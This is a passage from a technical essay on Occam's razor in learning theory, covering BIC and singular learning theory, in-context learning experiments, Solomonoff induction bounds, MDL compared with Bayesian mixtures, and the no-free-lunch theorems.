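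Each parameter thus adds half the base-2 logarithm of n to the penalty, which is 5 bits at 1,000 examples and 10 bits at a million. This is roughly the number of bits needed to write a parameter to a precision of 1/√n, so the penalty is a description length for the fitted parameters. It grows with the number of examples, though ever more slowly, whereas the initial advantage of a shorter hypothesis is fixed.

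An extra parameter is worth adding once the improvement in fit, which grows in proportion to n, exceeds this penalty. If 60% of tosses are heads, the unknown-bias family scores better than the fair coin after about 106 tosses. If 51% are heads, it takes about 24,000, because the KL divergence of the fair coin is then only 0.0002 nats per toss.

### Models with redundant parameters

Neural networks are not regular. For example, if the weight on a hidden unit's output is zero in a small network, the weights on its inputs can take any value without changing what the network computes. BIC would almost never favour a large network, because d is enormous, but the approximation behind BIC does not hold for models that are not regular. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) points out that applying BIC to them is a mathematical error.

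Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* replaces d/2 with the *learning coefficient* λ. As ε shrinks, the prior probability of parameter values whose distributions are within a KL divergence of ε from the truth shrinks roughly like ε^λ. The coefficient is at most d/2. It equals d/2 in a regular model and may be much smaller in a singular model, because many parameter values give nearly the same distribution.

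Levine illustrates this with two parameters, a and b, that each range from −1 to 1. If the KL divergence is a² + b², the values with a divergence of at most 0.0001 form a disc that covers 0.008% of the square. If it is a²b², the model matches the truth whenever either parameter is zero, and the values within the same threshold form a cross along both axes that covers 5.6%, about 700 times as much. The learning coefficient is 1 for the disc and 1/2 for the cross.

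λ ln n replaces (d/2) ln n in the evidence, up to smaller terms. If the model contains the truth, the expected KL divergence between the truth and the predictions of a mixture over all parameter values is also about λ/n for large n. This is d/(2n) for every truth in a regular model, but in a singular model λ depends on the truth and can be smaller when the truth is simple relative to the model.

Suppose a model multiplies each of ten inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and multiplies the sum by an output weight to predict a noisy number. It has eleven parameters, so d/2 is 5.5. If the true output depends on the inputs, doubling the output weight and halving the other ten leaves the predictions unchanged, so one of the eleven directions is redundant and λ is 10/2 = 5. If the inputs don't affect the output at all, the model matches the truth whenever the output weight is zero, whatever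 the other ten weights are, so only one direction matters and λ is 1/2. To bring the expected error down to 0.001 nats, the mixture predictor needs about 5,000 examples in the first case and about 500 in the second. The learner uses the same model and prior in both cases and isn't told when the inputs are irrelevant.

Murfet and colleagues tried to measure the effect in a network with two inputs, five hidden units and 21 parameters. They generated data from versions of the network with three, four or five active hidden units and estimated λ by sampling from the posterior. The estimates rose from 0.526 to 0.540 to 0.555 as the number of active units increased. This trend agrees with the theory and also appeared with a second type of hidden unit. But the increases are smaller than the standard deviations of the first two estimates, which were about 0.025. All three estimates are also far below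 d/2, which is 10.5, and the last is far below the value of 8 that a simple count of non-redundant directions would give. Murfet and colleagues infer that the fit does not worsen quadratically near the true parameters, but the sampler may instead have explored too little of the parameter space.

The λ/n formula gives the error when predictions are averaged over the whole posterior. A learner that commits to a single best-fitting parameter setting also has an error proportional to 1/n, but in singular models the constant is generally larger. Murfet and colleagues checked this in small networks by comparing a single trained setting with an approximate Bayesian average over the last one or two layers. The average had a lower error constant in all four designs they tried, with 3.1 against 5.3 in one of them.

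Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the training error and ends at a single setting. Levine lists as an open problem whether gradient descent also favours solutions with a small λ. (The prior that random network weights induce over functions is a related but separate question, which a later section covers.)

Watanabe's formulas also describe a fixed model as the number of examples grows without limit, so they poorly describe a network with more parameters than examples. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, derive bounds for finite samples that depend on λ instead of the number of parameters. The bounds apply to learners that weight each parameter setting by its prior and its fit to the training data, and they assume that extreme losses are rare. Wang and Yang work them out for neural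 networks and for filling in the missing entries of a table that depends on only a few underlying factors. Because these are upper bounds, they cannot rank two learners.

### The learning coefficient as a description length

In regular models, writing down the parameters to a useful precision takes a length of (d/2) ln n. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, prove a matching result for singular models. A code like an MDL learner's, which describes a distribution from the model and then the data, can come within about λ ln n of the length of the best possible code, which would require knowing the true distribution. The code gives short descriptions to distributions that occupy a large volume of parameter space, because specifying a setting that yields one of them takes less precision.

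They then tested whether networks with a larger estimated λ are harder to compress. They used models of up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models saved at many stages of training. For each saved copy, they rounded the weights to a limited number of levels and found the fewest levels that kept the increase in loss, the model's average prediction error, below 0.5. This number rose linearly with the estimated λ over a large part of training (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit).

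The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because Urdshals and colleagues left some saved copies out of the fits, and because λ rose steadily during training, so another quantity that increases with training would also correlate with λ. They say their main limitations are that the estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values. The experiment also measures how well a trained network compresses, not how many examples it needed to learn.

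### Choosing between simple and complex rules in a prompt

Language models can learn a task from examples in their prompt without any change to their weights. Researchers can test directly whether this *in-context learning* follows the odds calculated above.

Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues give a reason to expect that it does in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (2025). During training, a model predicts each item of a sequence from the earlier ones, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual item. The sum of these losses over a data set is the length of a *prequential code*, which encodes each item using a prediction from the earlier ones. A model with a low total loss across many different tasks must need few examples to predict well on each. For an ideal Bayesian learner, this total is exactly the negative logarithm of the evidence, so it includes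 the Occam factor.

The argument is about what training rewards, which actual models may not achieve. Elmoznino and colleagues themselves report that current methods for training in-context learners are prone to underfitting and can fail on tasks unlike those in training.

Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, set up a choice between a simple and a complex family of *Markov chains*, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the last few symbols. In an order-1 chain they depend on the last symbol, and in an order-3 chain they depend on the last three. With an alphabet of three symbols, an order-1 chain has 6 free probabilities and an order-3 chain has 54. Every order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain whose probabilities ignore the two earlier symbols, so order-3 chains can describe everything order-1 chains can.

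They trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, on sequences of 300 symbols. Each sequence came from a new random chain, with order 1 or order 3 equally likely. They then tested the network on sequences from chains it had never seen, comparing its predictions for the next symbol with those from several ways of counting symbols in the prompt. On order-1 sequences, its predictions were closest to the frequencies with which each symbol had followed the most recent symbol earlier in the prompt. On order-3 sequences, they were closest to the frequencies based on the three most recent symbols. A similar network trained on orders 1 and 2 also matched the right order each time.

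Deora and colleagues explain this with the penalty of ½ ln n per parameter. The order-3 family has 48 more parameters, so its penalty is larger by 24 ln n. If the sequence comes from an order-1 chain, both families eventually fit about equally well, so the penalty favors the order-1 family. If it comes from an order-3 chain, the larger family's advantage in fit grows in proportion to n and eventually outweighs the penalty. At n = 300, the formula gives a penalty difference of 137 nats, which is an overestimate because each of the 27 three-symbol combinations appears only about 11 times in the prompt and the constants that the formula leaves out still matter.

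The regression experiments show the saving in examples more directly. Each prompt contained input-output pairs, where the input was a list of 10 or 20 numbers and the output was a weighted sum of them. In the simple family, the weights on the second half of the list were all zero. With 20 numbers and no noise, 10 examples are enough to determine the ten weights of a simple rule, but a learner that allows all 20 weights to be nonzero needs 20. Between those two sizes, both families contain rules that fit every example exactly. When the true rule was simple, the transformer's predictions in this range were much closer to those of the ten-weight solution, which matches the true rule exactly.

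This preference came from the training data. When Deora and colleagues trained a transformer only on order-3 chains, it used order-3 statistics on order-1 sequences too, and a transformer trained only on the complex regression rules did not find the simple solution either. In Bayesian terms, these networks had learned a prior with no weight on the simple family. When the training data included both order-1 and order-3 chains, the network learned to use order-1 statistics for order-1 sequences even if their share was very small, but the order-3 chains became harder to learn as that share rose.

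The networks also did not reliably select orders that were missing from their training data. When Deora and colleagues trained a network on orders 1 and 3, its predictions on order-2 sequences did not clearly match those of any single order, and on order-4 sequences it used order-3 statistics. LSTMs, an older type of network, needed considerably more capacity than transformers to select the right order consistently.

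### Tests on large language models

Deora and colleagues also tested GPT-4, which was already trained on a vast range of text. Each prompt contained labelled strings of five to seven bits. The simple rule labelled a string with its first bit, and the complex rule used the majority value of three other bits. When both rules fitted every example but gave different answers to the final question, GPT-4's answers followed the simple rule. When the examples fitted the complex rule and contradicted the simple one, its answers agreed more with the complex rule.

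As Deora and colleagues describe the prompts, the second result does not show that GPT-4 learned the majority rule. The two rules disagree on every example and on the question, so a third rule, answering with the opposite of the first bit, would fit all the examples and give the same answer as the majority rule. This third rule is also simpler than the majority rule. Each test used only 50 prompts, and the simple rule always involved the first bit, which a model might favour for reasons unrelated to simplicity.

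Newer models still often fail to find the simplest explanation when they have to construct it themselves. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) wrote puzzles about invented categories arranged in a tree, like a biological classification. They hid some of the facts and asked language models for hypotheses to explain a list of observations. If rats and squirrels are both rodents and the observations show that members of both are mammals, the best answer is "all rodents are mammals". Separate statements about rats and squirrels would explain the same observations with two hypotheses instead of one. The current version of the study includes OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken.

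Sun and Saparov counted an answer as weakly correct if it explained all the observations and strongly correct if it also matched the simplest set of hypotheses. They scored simplicity by dividing the average number of times each hypothesis helped to explain an observation by the same average for the simplest set. In one of their examples, the simplest set has three hypotheses, each used three times. A set of five hypotheses used ten times in total averages two, so it scores two-thirds, or 0.67.

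With one hidden fact and a tree of height 1, all the models in the basic test scored above 80% on both measures. With several hidden facts, accuracy fell from above 80% to below 50% for every model except GPT-4o when tree height rose from 1 to 2, although the average number of hidden facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. GPT-5.4 and o3 did better than Meta's Llama 3 70B and often explained nearly all the observations in small trees, but they found the simplest explanation less often. This gap remained for every model and prompting method. One common error was to repeat an observation as its own explanation, which is equivalent to storing the data in a table.

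Eight worked examples in the prompt improved the results on larger trees when the examples used trees as large as the one in the question. Examples with only the smallest trees did not help much. Sun and Saparov also trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on puzzles of this kind, which raised its rate of strongly correct answers by 11 percentage points on the smallest trees and 1.5 points on trees of height 4.

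These results do not contradict those of Deora and colleagues, because the tasks are different. The transformers trained on Markov chains had to weigh two families that appeared many times in training. The models that Sun and Saparov tested had to search through many combinations of possible facts, and a model may fail to find the simplest explanation even if it would select that explanation once found.

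## How fast does a predictor converge with a prior over all programs?

The comparisons so far assumed i.i.d. data, but many processes don't produce it. Tomorrow's weather depends on today's, and a short program generates the digits of π with no randomness. Ray Solomonoff's convergence theorem covers such processes. If a predictor averages over every computable hypothesis, its total error on an infinite sequence is at most about the description length of the true process. A learner that predicts with only the best single hypothesis may accumulate exponentially more error.

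### Predicting the next symbol

A predictor sees a sequence of 0s and 1s one symbol at a time. Before each symbol, it uses all the previous symbols to assign probabilities to 0 and 1.

A hypothesis is now a probability distribution over whole sequences, and the probability it gives the next symbol may depend on the entire past. "Every symbol is a fair coin toss" is one hypothesis, and "0001 repeats forever" is another. A hypothesis can also mix random and deterministic symbols, for example by alternating coin tosses with the binary digits of π.

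The learner considers every distribution ν that a program can compute and gives it the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K is Kolmogorov complexity. Some programs stop producing output, and no general method can identify them all in advance, so the class has to include hypotheses whose next-symbol probabilities sum to less than 1. This causes no problem as long as the true distribution μ always produces a next symbol.

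The mixture ξ gives a string x the probability

ξ(x) = the sum of 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x) over all hypotheses ν.

Its probability for the next symbol is ξ of the string with that symbol appended, divided by ξ of the string so far, so it is a mixture predictor of the kind described earlier.

A nearly identical predictor appears if we feed random bits to a universal computer and ask how often its output starts with x. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* derives the mixture this way. If every history were equally likely, we could learn nothing about the future from the past. Choosing each program bit uniformly at random instead gives a hypothesis with an L-bit program a weight of at least 2^(−L), which favors short programs without a separate assumption. The weights differ somewhat from 2^(−K), because a hypothesis's weight includes all the programs that produce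 it, while K is the length of the shortest one alone.

### The convergence theorem

Let w be the prior weight of the true distribution μ. The mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is w × μ(x), so for every string x

ξ(x) ≥ w × μ(x), and therefore ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ ln(1/w).

The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each given the symbols before it. The logarithm on the left is therefore a sum with one term per step, the logarithm of the true probability of that symbol divided by the mixture's probability for it. If we average over the sequences that μ generates, the term for each step becomes the expected KL divergence of the mixture's prediction from the true one. So for any number of steps,

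total expected KL divergence ≤ ln(1/w) = K(μ) ln 2.

The right-hand side does not depend on the number of steps, so the bound also holds for an infinite sequence. Solomonoff published the theorem in 1978 in *Complexity-Based Induction Systems*, fourteen years after proposing the mixture. The proof assumes only that μ is in the class, not that the observations are independent. K depends on the choice of universal machine, which adds a constant that a later section discusses.

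For a process with a 1,000-bit description, the total is at most 693 nats, which averages less than 0.007 nats per step over the first 100,000 steps.

Many papers state the theorem in terms of squared error. If the true probability of a 1 is y and the predicted probability is z, then 2(y − z)² is at most the KL divergence. The expected sum of (y − z)² over all steps is therefore at most ½ K(μ) ln 2, or about 0.35 K(μ). Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* uses this form. Other papers give K(μ) ln 2 because they add the squared differences for both symbols, which are equal.

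With K(μ) = 1,000, the expected total squared error is at most 347. Each prediction that is off by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to this total, so the expected number of such predictions in the whole infinite sequence is at most about 34,700. The chance of more than 3.47 million of them is at most 1%. Because the expected total error is finite, the predicted probabilities converge to the true ones with probability 1.

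When the process itself is random, even a predictor that knows μ makes mistakes. Hutter compares this informed predictor with the mixture when each samples its guess for the next symbol from its own probabilities. If the informed predictor makes E mistakes on average, the mixture makes fewer than H + √(2EH) more, where H is the total KL divergence so far. With H at its limit of 693 nats and E at one million, the mixture makes at most about 38,000 extra mistakes, or 3.8% more than the informed predictor. With E at 100 million, the excess is below 0.4%.

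### Mistakes on a sequence without randomness

Suppose the shortest program that generates the sequence is 1,000 bits long. The true distribution gives the sequence probability 1, so the mixture gives every initial part of it a probability of at least 2^(−1,000). That probability is the product of the probabilities the mixture gives to the correct symbols. Each time the mixture gives the correct symbol a probability below 1/2, the product falls by more than half, so this can happen at most 1,000 times, however long the sequence is.

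We can also see this by tracking the total weight of the surviving hypotheses. If every hypothesis makes definite predictions, the mixture favours the wrong symbol only when hypotheses with at least half of that weight predicted it. Those hypotheses then drop out, so each mistake at least halves the total. The total starts at 1 or less and can't fall below the 2^(−1,000) that belongs to the true sequence, so there can be at most 1,000 mistakes.

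No predictor can do much better on every sequence of this complexity. For any predictor, there is a sequence whose first 1,000 symbols are each the opposite of its guess and whose remaining symbols are all 0. The predictor gets the first 1,000 symbols wrong. We can describe this sequence by listing its first 1,000 symbols and stating how many there are, so its complexity is at most slightly above 1,000 bits.

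A similar argument shows that no program can compute the mixture's predictions. If one could, another program could generate a sequence by always choosing a symbol to which the mixture gives at most 60%. (The margin above 50% allows for rounding.) That sequence would be computable and so have finite complexity, which means the lower bound on ξ would keep the probability of its first n symbols at or above some fixed positive weight. But that probability would be at most 0.6^n, which eventually drops below any such weight, a contradiction. Real predictors can therefore only approximate the one in the theorem.

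### When the errors come

The theorem limits the total error over all steps, but a large error can still come very late. Suppose a sequence consists of 0s for 741,309 steps and 1s after that. Its complexity is essentially that of the number 741,309, roughly 20 to 30 bits. After a few hundred thousand 0s, the mixture gives another 0 a probability very close to 1. At the switch, it gives the 1 a probability of about 2^(−K(741,309)), somewhere between one in a million and one in a billion. Nearly all the error that the theorem allows for this sequence comes at that one step.

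The mixture cannot give a high probability to a switch at every possible time, because the probabilities that the first 1 comes at step 1, at step 2, and so on must sum to at most 1. It gives higher probability to times with short descriptions, so a switch right after step 1,048,576 (2^20) gets a higher probability than one right after step 741,309. For this reason, no simple formula gives the mixture's error at step t, whereas for a coin of unknown bias the error falls in proportion to 1/t.

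A learner can predict well without finding the true process, as with the parity rule that had one label reversed. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) gives an example with two hypotheses. The truth is an endless run of 0s, and its rival says that a 1 appears at step t with probability 2^(−t). If the truth starts with a weight of 1/8 and the rival with 7/8, the rival's posterior probability never falls below about two thirds, because it gives the endless run of 0s a probability of 29%. The rival's predictions soon become almost the same as the true ones, so its weight adds very little to the learner's prediction error.

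### How much error is still to come

After seeing a string x, we can repeat the derivation with posterior weights in place of prior ones. The expected KL divergence, summed over all future steps, is at most ln(1/p), where p is the posterior probability of the true distribution. If p is 50%, the bound is about 0.69 nats. For a small class of hypotheses, a learner can calculate each one's posterior weight, and so the bound that holds if that hypothesis is true.

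Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, bound the remaining error by description length. If the learner has seen a string x of n symbols, the future error is at most

(K(μ|x) + K(n)) ln 2,

up to a constant, where K(μ|x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs μ when it has x as input. If the past already reveals the process, K(μ|x) is close to zero.

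The class of all computable hypotheses includes some that change their behaviour at a set time, and the proof uses one of them. This hypothesis copies the mixture for the first n steps, then starts afresh with x as input and gives each distribution ν a weight of 2^(−K(ν|x)). Its description takes about K(n) bits, mostly to specify when to restart. It gives x the same probability as the mixture does, so its posterior weight after x is still about 2^(−K(n)). Within it, μ has a weight of 2^(−K(μ|x)). Multiplying the two weights and taking the logarithm gives the bound.

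For example, suppose a predictor sees the same picture over and over, and each symbol of the sequence is a complete 512 × 512 image in 24-bit colour. A random image of this size takes 6.3 million bits to describe, so Solomonoff's bound allows millions of nats of error. A real photograph might compress by a factor of 10 to 100, which still leaves a very large bound. But a person who has seen the picture a few times expects to see it again, and the new bound shows that the mixture also learns to predict it. After the first image, K(μ|x) is the length of the instruction "repeat this", so the remaining error is at most a constant.

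This depends on the predictor seeing the image after each guess. If it learns only whether each guess was right, it may have to try every possible image, which could take about 2^(6.3 million) guesses.

The extra term K(n) can't be dropped. In the sequence that switches from 0s to 1s, consider the moment after the last of the 741,309 zeros. A program given this string as input can count the zeros and output "switch now", so K(μ|x) is tiny. Yet the mixture's log loss on the next step is 20 to 30 bits. The string's length gives the switch point only if the predictor already knows that the switch comes next, and nothing distinguishes this length from the earlier ones it has passed through.

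Chernov and colleagues therefore define a stricter conditional complexity. A program may read the past symbol by symbol but must decide for itself when it has read enough, so it would give the same output if the past went on longer. With this change, they can replace K(n) by the complexity of a single number that measures how untypical the past is of μ. (The number is log₂(ξ(x)/μ(x)), rounded up, and it stays small for most of the sequences that μ generates.)

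Suppose a sequence repeats a block of n zeros followed by a 1, and the learner has just seen the first block. The bound with the length term gives about K(n) bits, perhaps 25 for an arbitrary n near one million. A program that reads the past can stop at the first 1 and recover n, so the stricter complexity is a constant. The remaining term is the complexity of the number K(n), which is only a few bits.

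### Averaging against picking one model

An MDL learner uses only its shortest-code hypothesis, which is also the one with the highest posterior weight. Poland and Hutter distinguish two ways to predict with it. The *static* predictor finds the best hypothesis for the past and uses its prediction for the next symbol. They remark that training a neural network with a complexity penalty and then predicting with that network approximates this. The *dynamic* predictor finds the best hypothesis for the past followed by a 0 and the best one for the past followed by a 1, then converts the two code lengths into odds.

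The dynamic and static predictors both converge to the true probabilities if the true distribution is in the class, and their total errors are finite. But their error bounds are far larger than the mixture's. If w is the prior weight of the true distribution, the total expected squared error, counting both symbols, is at most ln(1/w) for the mixture, 1/w + ln(1/w) for the dynamic predictor, and 21/w for the static predictor. For a true distribution that takes 20 bits to describe, ln(1/w) is about 14 and 1/w is about a million.

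The term 1/w comes from a normalization loss that the mixture doesn't have. Let ρ(x) be the largest value of prior weight times probability that any hypothesis achieves on the string x. If one hypothesis is best for x followed by 0 and another is best for x followed by 1, then ρ(x0) + ρ(x1) may be as large as 2ρ(x). The dynamic predictor then has to scale its probabilities down to make them sum to 1, which also lowers the probability of the symbol that actually comes next.

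If every hypothesis always continues, this scaling adds a total expected loss of at most 1/w. Let S_t be the sum of ρ(x) over all strings of t symbols. S_t can't exceed 1, because ρ(x) is at most ξ(x). The expected loss added at the next step, in nats, is at most the average of (ρ(x0) + ρ(x1) − ρ(x))/ρ(x) over the strings x that μ generates. Since μ(x)/ρ(x) is at most 1/w, this average is at most (S_{t+1} − S_t)/w. When we add up the steps, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total is at most 1/w.

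Poland and Hutter show with an example that the bound can't be much smaller in general. Take 1,024 hypotheses, each with a 10-bit description. The true one is an endless run of 1s. False hypothesis i, for i from 1 to 1,023, predicts i − 1 ones and then 0s forever. The first symbol refutes only false hypothesis 1, the second refutes false hypothesis 2, and so on.

At every step, exactly one surviving rival predicts a 0. The dynamic predictor compares the best hypothesis that predicts a 0 with the best one that predicts a 1. Both take 10 bits to describe and fit the data so far perfectly, so it gives each symbol 50%. Each of the 1,023 steps adds 1/2 to the squared error, for a total of 511.5.

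The mixture, by contrast, gives the 0 a probability of 1/1,024 at the first step, because one hypothesis in 1,024 predicts it. The probability rises slowly as other hypotheses are eliminated, reaching 1/10 when ten hypotheses are left and 1/2 only at the last of the 1,023 steps. The total squared error is about 1.3.

The number of mistakes the static predictor makes depends on how it breaks ties. If it chooses the truth, it makes none. If the hypotheses that switch earlier have slightly larger weights, it always uses the rival that is about to fail and makes 1,023 mistakes in a row. Chernov and colleagues give the intuition that a mistake by the mixture eliminates hypotheses with half of the total weight, while a mistake by an MDL learner may eliminate only one hypothesis.

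The example relies on a language that gives an endless run of 1s the same description length as each of a thousand more complicated sequences. In an ordinary programming language, the program for that run would be among the shortest, and an MDL learner would adopt it at once. The gap may therefore be smaller with a prior over all programs. Poland and Hutter (2004), in *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences*, report that for sequences without randomness, the total error of the shortest-program predictor is at most a constant times the cube of the sequence's complexity. The constant depends on the universal machine and may be enormous.

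### Why the shortest rule does well on i.i.d. data

The Occam bound guarantees that the shortest rule that fits i.i.d. data soon has a small error, but the same kind of learner can make 1,023 mistakes in a row if the data come in an unfavorable order.

Each of the same 1,024 hypotheses can be treated as a rule that labels the positions 1 to 1,023. The true rule labels every position 1, and rival i labels position i and all later ones 0. Suppose the positions are drawn at random, with replacement, instead of in order. Drawing position 600 refutes rivals 1 to 600 at once, so a typical draw eliminates a large share of the surviving rivals.

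If the learner breaks ties as badly as before, always choosing the surviving rival that switches earliest, it makes a mistake only when a draw is higher than all previous ones. Position 1,023 is certain to cause a mistake when it first comes up. Position 1,022 causes one only if it comes up before 1,023, which has a chance of 1/2, and position 1,021 only if it comes up before both, which has a chance of 1/3. The expected number of mistakes is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,023, or about 7.5.

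With the same learner, hypotheses and labels, random order reduces the number of mistakes from 1,023 to 7.5. On i.i.d. data, a rule that is often wrong usually makes a mistake early. In an arbitrary sequence, a rule may fit perfectly for any number of steps and then fail, and its past success doesn't help predict when.

This doesn't remove the exponential gap entirely, even for i.i.d. data. In *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences*, Poland and Hutter (2006) consider tosses of a fair coin, where the other hypotheses have biases of 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, each half as far from 1/2 as the one before. There are 2^N hypotheses, including the truth, and each is encoded in N bits. They prove that the static predictor's total expected squared error in the probability of heads is at least (2^N − 5)/84. With N = 20, this lower bound is about 12,500, while the mixture's error is at most 7.

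These losses come from the rival hypotheses closest to the truth. It takes about 4^k tosses to tell a fair coin from one whose bias is 2^(−k) away from 1/2. Until the learner can tell them apart, it may use the wrong bias, which adds a loss of about 4^(−k) per toss. Each rival therefore adds a roughly constant amount to the total loss, and there are about a million rivals.

The error at any one step is still small. Poland and Hutter prove that after n tosses the expected squared error is at most about K/n, so the total over n tosses can't grow faster than K ln n. An explicit version of the bound implies that the total for N = 20 can't reach 12,500 before roughly 10^25 tosses. They consider this tolerable in practice. In the sequence of 1s, by contrast, the error stays at its full size from the first step until the last rival is ruled out.

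The gap also disappears for many priors on coin biases. It arises in the example because a million biases lie close to 1/2 and all have equally short descriptions. If the biases within 2^(−k) of the true one need descriptions whose length grows in proportion to k, the total error of the MDL learner is at most a constant times K. This holds, for instance, when biases are written as binary fractions and each digit adds at least one bit to the description. In simulations with such a code, Poland and Hutter found a total error of at most half of K. Other researchers have shown that penalizing complexity slightly more than usual gives strong guarantees for the error at each step on i.i.d. data.

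In a prior over all programs, some biases very close to 1/2 have short descriptions, such as 1/2 + 2^(−1,000,000). Poland and Hutter could not apply their theorem to this case and offered only a conjecture, which would give a small bound for some of the biases. They also left open which conditions weaker than i.i.d. would protect a learner that picks a single model.

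## Is it simplicity that helps, or any prior that favours the truth?

The number of examples a learner needs depends on the prior probability it gives the true rule, regardless of why it gives that probability. A complexity prior is only one way to assign these probabilities, so critics of Occam's razor are right that the theorems do not depend on simplicity. There is much less support for the further claim, made by some critics, that a preference for short rules is no better than any other. That preference requires few extra examples when the true rule is long, and the data people collect are far more regular than data chosen at random.

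### A short list of long rules

The proof of the Occam bound uses description lengths only to limit the number of competing rules. In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi objects that any equally small set of rules would be just as safe to choose from, however complicated those rules are.

Suppose that before seeing any data, someone fills in 1,024 tables by tossing coins, each with a label for all 1,048,576 possible 20-bit inputs. Each table almost certainly takes about a million bits to describe, but a learner that has the list can give each one a weight of 1/1,024. If the truth is on the list, the bound gives (6.9 + 4.6)/0.05, or about 231 examples, for an error of 5% with 99% confidence. The bound is the same for a true rule with a ten-bit description.

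As an example, Shalizi numbers all possible rules in some order and keeps only those whose serial number is m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than the number of examples. With 1,000 examples there are 168 such rules, and the largest serial number has about 10^2,990 digits. The chance that any of these rules has an error above 5% and still fits all the examples is at most 168 × 0.95^1,000, or about 10^(−20).

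These rules are short in a general programming language, since a program can compute a rule's serial number from the formula and then look up the rule. But the objection doesn't depend on the formula. Shalizi adds that a random set of rules of the same density would work too, and most of those rules have no short description in any ordinary programming language.

Shalizi also asks why the simplest theory that fits the evidence should be a better guide to the truth than, say, the one whose statement has the fewest letters "e". The bound doesn't answer this, because a learner that turns letter counts into weights that sum to at most 1 before it sees the data gets an equally valid guarantee.

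The philosopher Daniel Herrmann published a related criticism in 2020, using "anti-Occam" algorithms. Zaman Keinath-Esmail and Ard Louis replied in 2025 that these algorithms are ill-defined. Shalizi disagrees, arguing that anti-Occam algorithms depend on how one represents the rules, but so do the original Occam algorithms.

### Any rule can be made short

Changing the description language can make any chosen rule short. Starting from any prefix code, we can give the chosen rule the one-bit description 0 and put a 1 in front of every other description, and the result is still a prefix code. If the chosen rule is a random table for 20-bit inputs, its sufficient sample falls from 14.5 million examples to 106. Every other description becomes one bit longer, so the sufficient sample for a 40-bit rule rises from 647 examples to 661.

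The only restriction is that the change must be made before seeing the data. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David accept this in their textbook, concluding that "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses" (quoted in Sterkenburg, 2026, *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*). The philosopher John Norton, whom Sterkenburg also discusses, infers that talk of simplicity stands in for background facts about the subject. On this view, a short description is a good guide to the truth only if someone has chosen the language so that true statements are short.

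This objection holds for single rules. Nothing in the theorems makes one language better than another, so the bound for a short rule helps only if the language suits the problem.

### Every learner ties on average

The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, seem to make the situation worse. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with a bowl of oatmeal that is tasty or not on each of three mornings. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible learners, each a fixed rule for guessing the next morning's result from the earlier ones.

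For any of these learners, each history gives a different record of which of the three guesses are right. This is because the learner makes the same guess on the first morning when two histories differ, and that guess is right in one and wrong in the other. The eight histories therefore produce all eight possible records. The learner makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Averaged over the eight histories, its error is 1/2, whether it expects patterns to continue or to break.

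*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) considers the 2^128 possible rules for assigning binary labels to seven-bit inputs. A learner that only allows hypotheses up to a certain complexity does better than chance on simple targets. Averaged over all targets, its error on unseen inputs is still 1/2, so it must do worse than chance on others.

Few targets benefit from a simplicity prior. Of the 2^n possible tables with n labels, at most 2^(n−c) can have descriptions of n − c bits or fewer, so at most a 2^(−c) share can be shortened by c bits. This share is one in 1,024 for ten bits and about one in 10^30 for a hundred. Shortening the description of a table with 1,048,576 labels by ten bits reduces the Occam bound by only about 140 examples out of 14.5 million. Halving the bound requires a description half as long as the table, and at most one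 table in 10^157,826 has one.

All this gives every target equal weight, which amounts to assuming that labels are coin tosses. Learning is impossible under that assumption, so all learners do equally badly.

Wolpert replied that anyone who prefers a distribution other than the uniform one must justify it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert must justify the uniform distribution, because he is the one claiming equivalence. They also doubt that it makes sense to speak of an objective probability distribution over learning problems.

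A weaker version of the theorem holds without averaging over problems. For every learner that maps data to conclusions, including an MDL learner, there is a problem on which it does badly while some other learner does well. If the truth is one of the 1,024 random tables, a learner that has the list of tables needs at most 231 examples. A learner that ranks rules by their length in an ordinary programming language has almost no basis for predicting the remaining outputs until it has seen most of the inputs.

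### The price of a wrong guess

A learner that doesn't know which of two priors to trust can average the weights they give each rule. The true rule then has at least half the weight that either prior gives it. Halving the weight adds one bit to the rule's description length, which adds about 14 examples to the sufficient sample at ε = 0.05.

A similar guarantee holds for a mixture of two predictors. On every sequence of data, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of either predictor alone by at most one bit.

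Suppose a combined predictor gives equal prior weight to two predictors, one that uses a complexity prior and one that treats every label as a fair coin toss. On 1,000 random labels, the coin-toss predictor loses 1,000 bits and the combined predictor loses at most 1,001. If a 40-bit rule produced the labels, the combined predictor loses at most 41 bits, while the coin-toss predictor still loses 1,000.

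This doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorems, which concern the number of mistakes and, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out, need not hold for other measures of error. If we count mistakes, the combined predictor still ties with every other learner on average, and on some sequences it guesses wrong nearly every time. But its loss on those sequences is at most one bit above that of coin tossing, so it must have given nearly even odds on most of the labels it got wrong.

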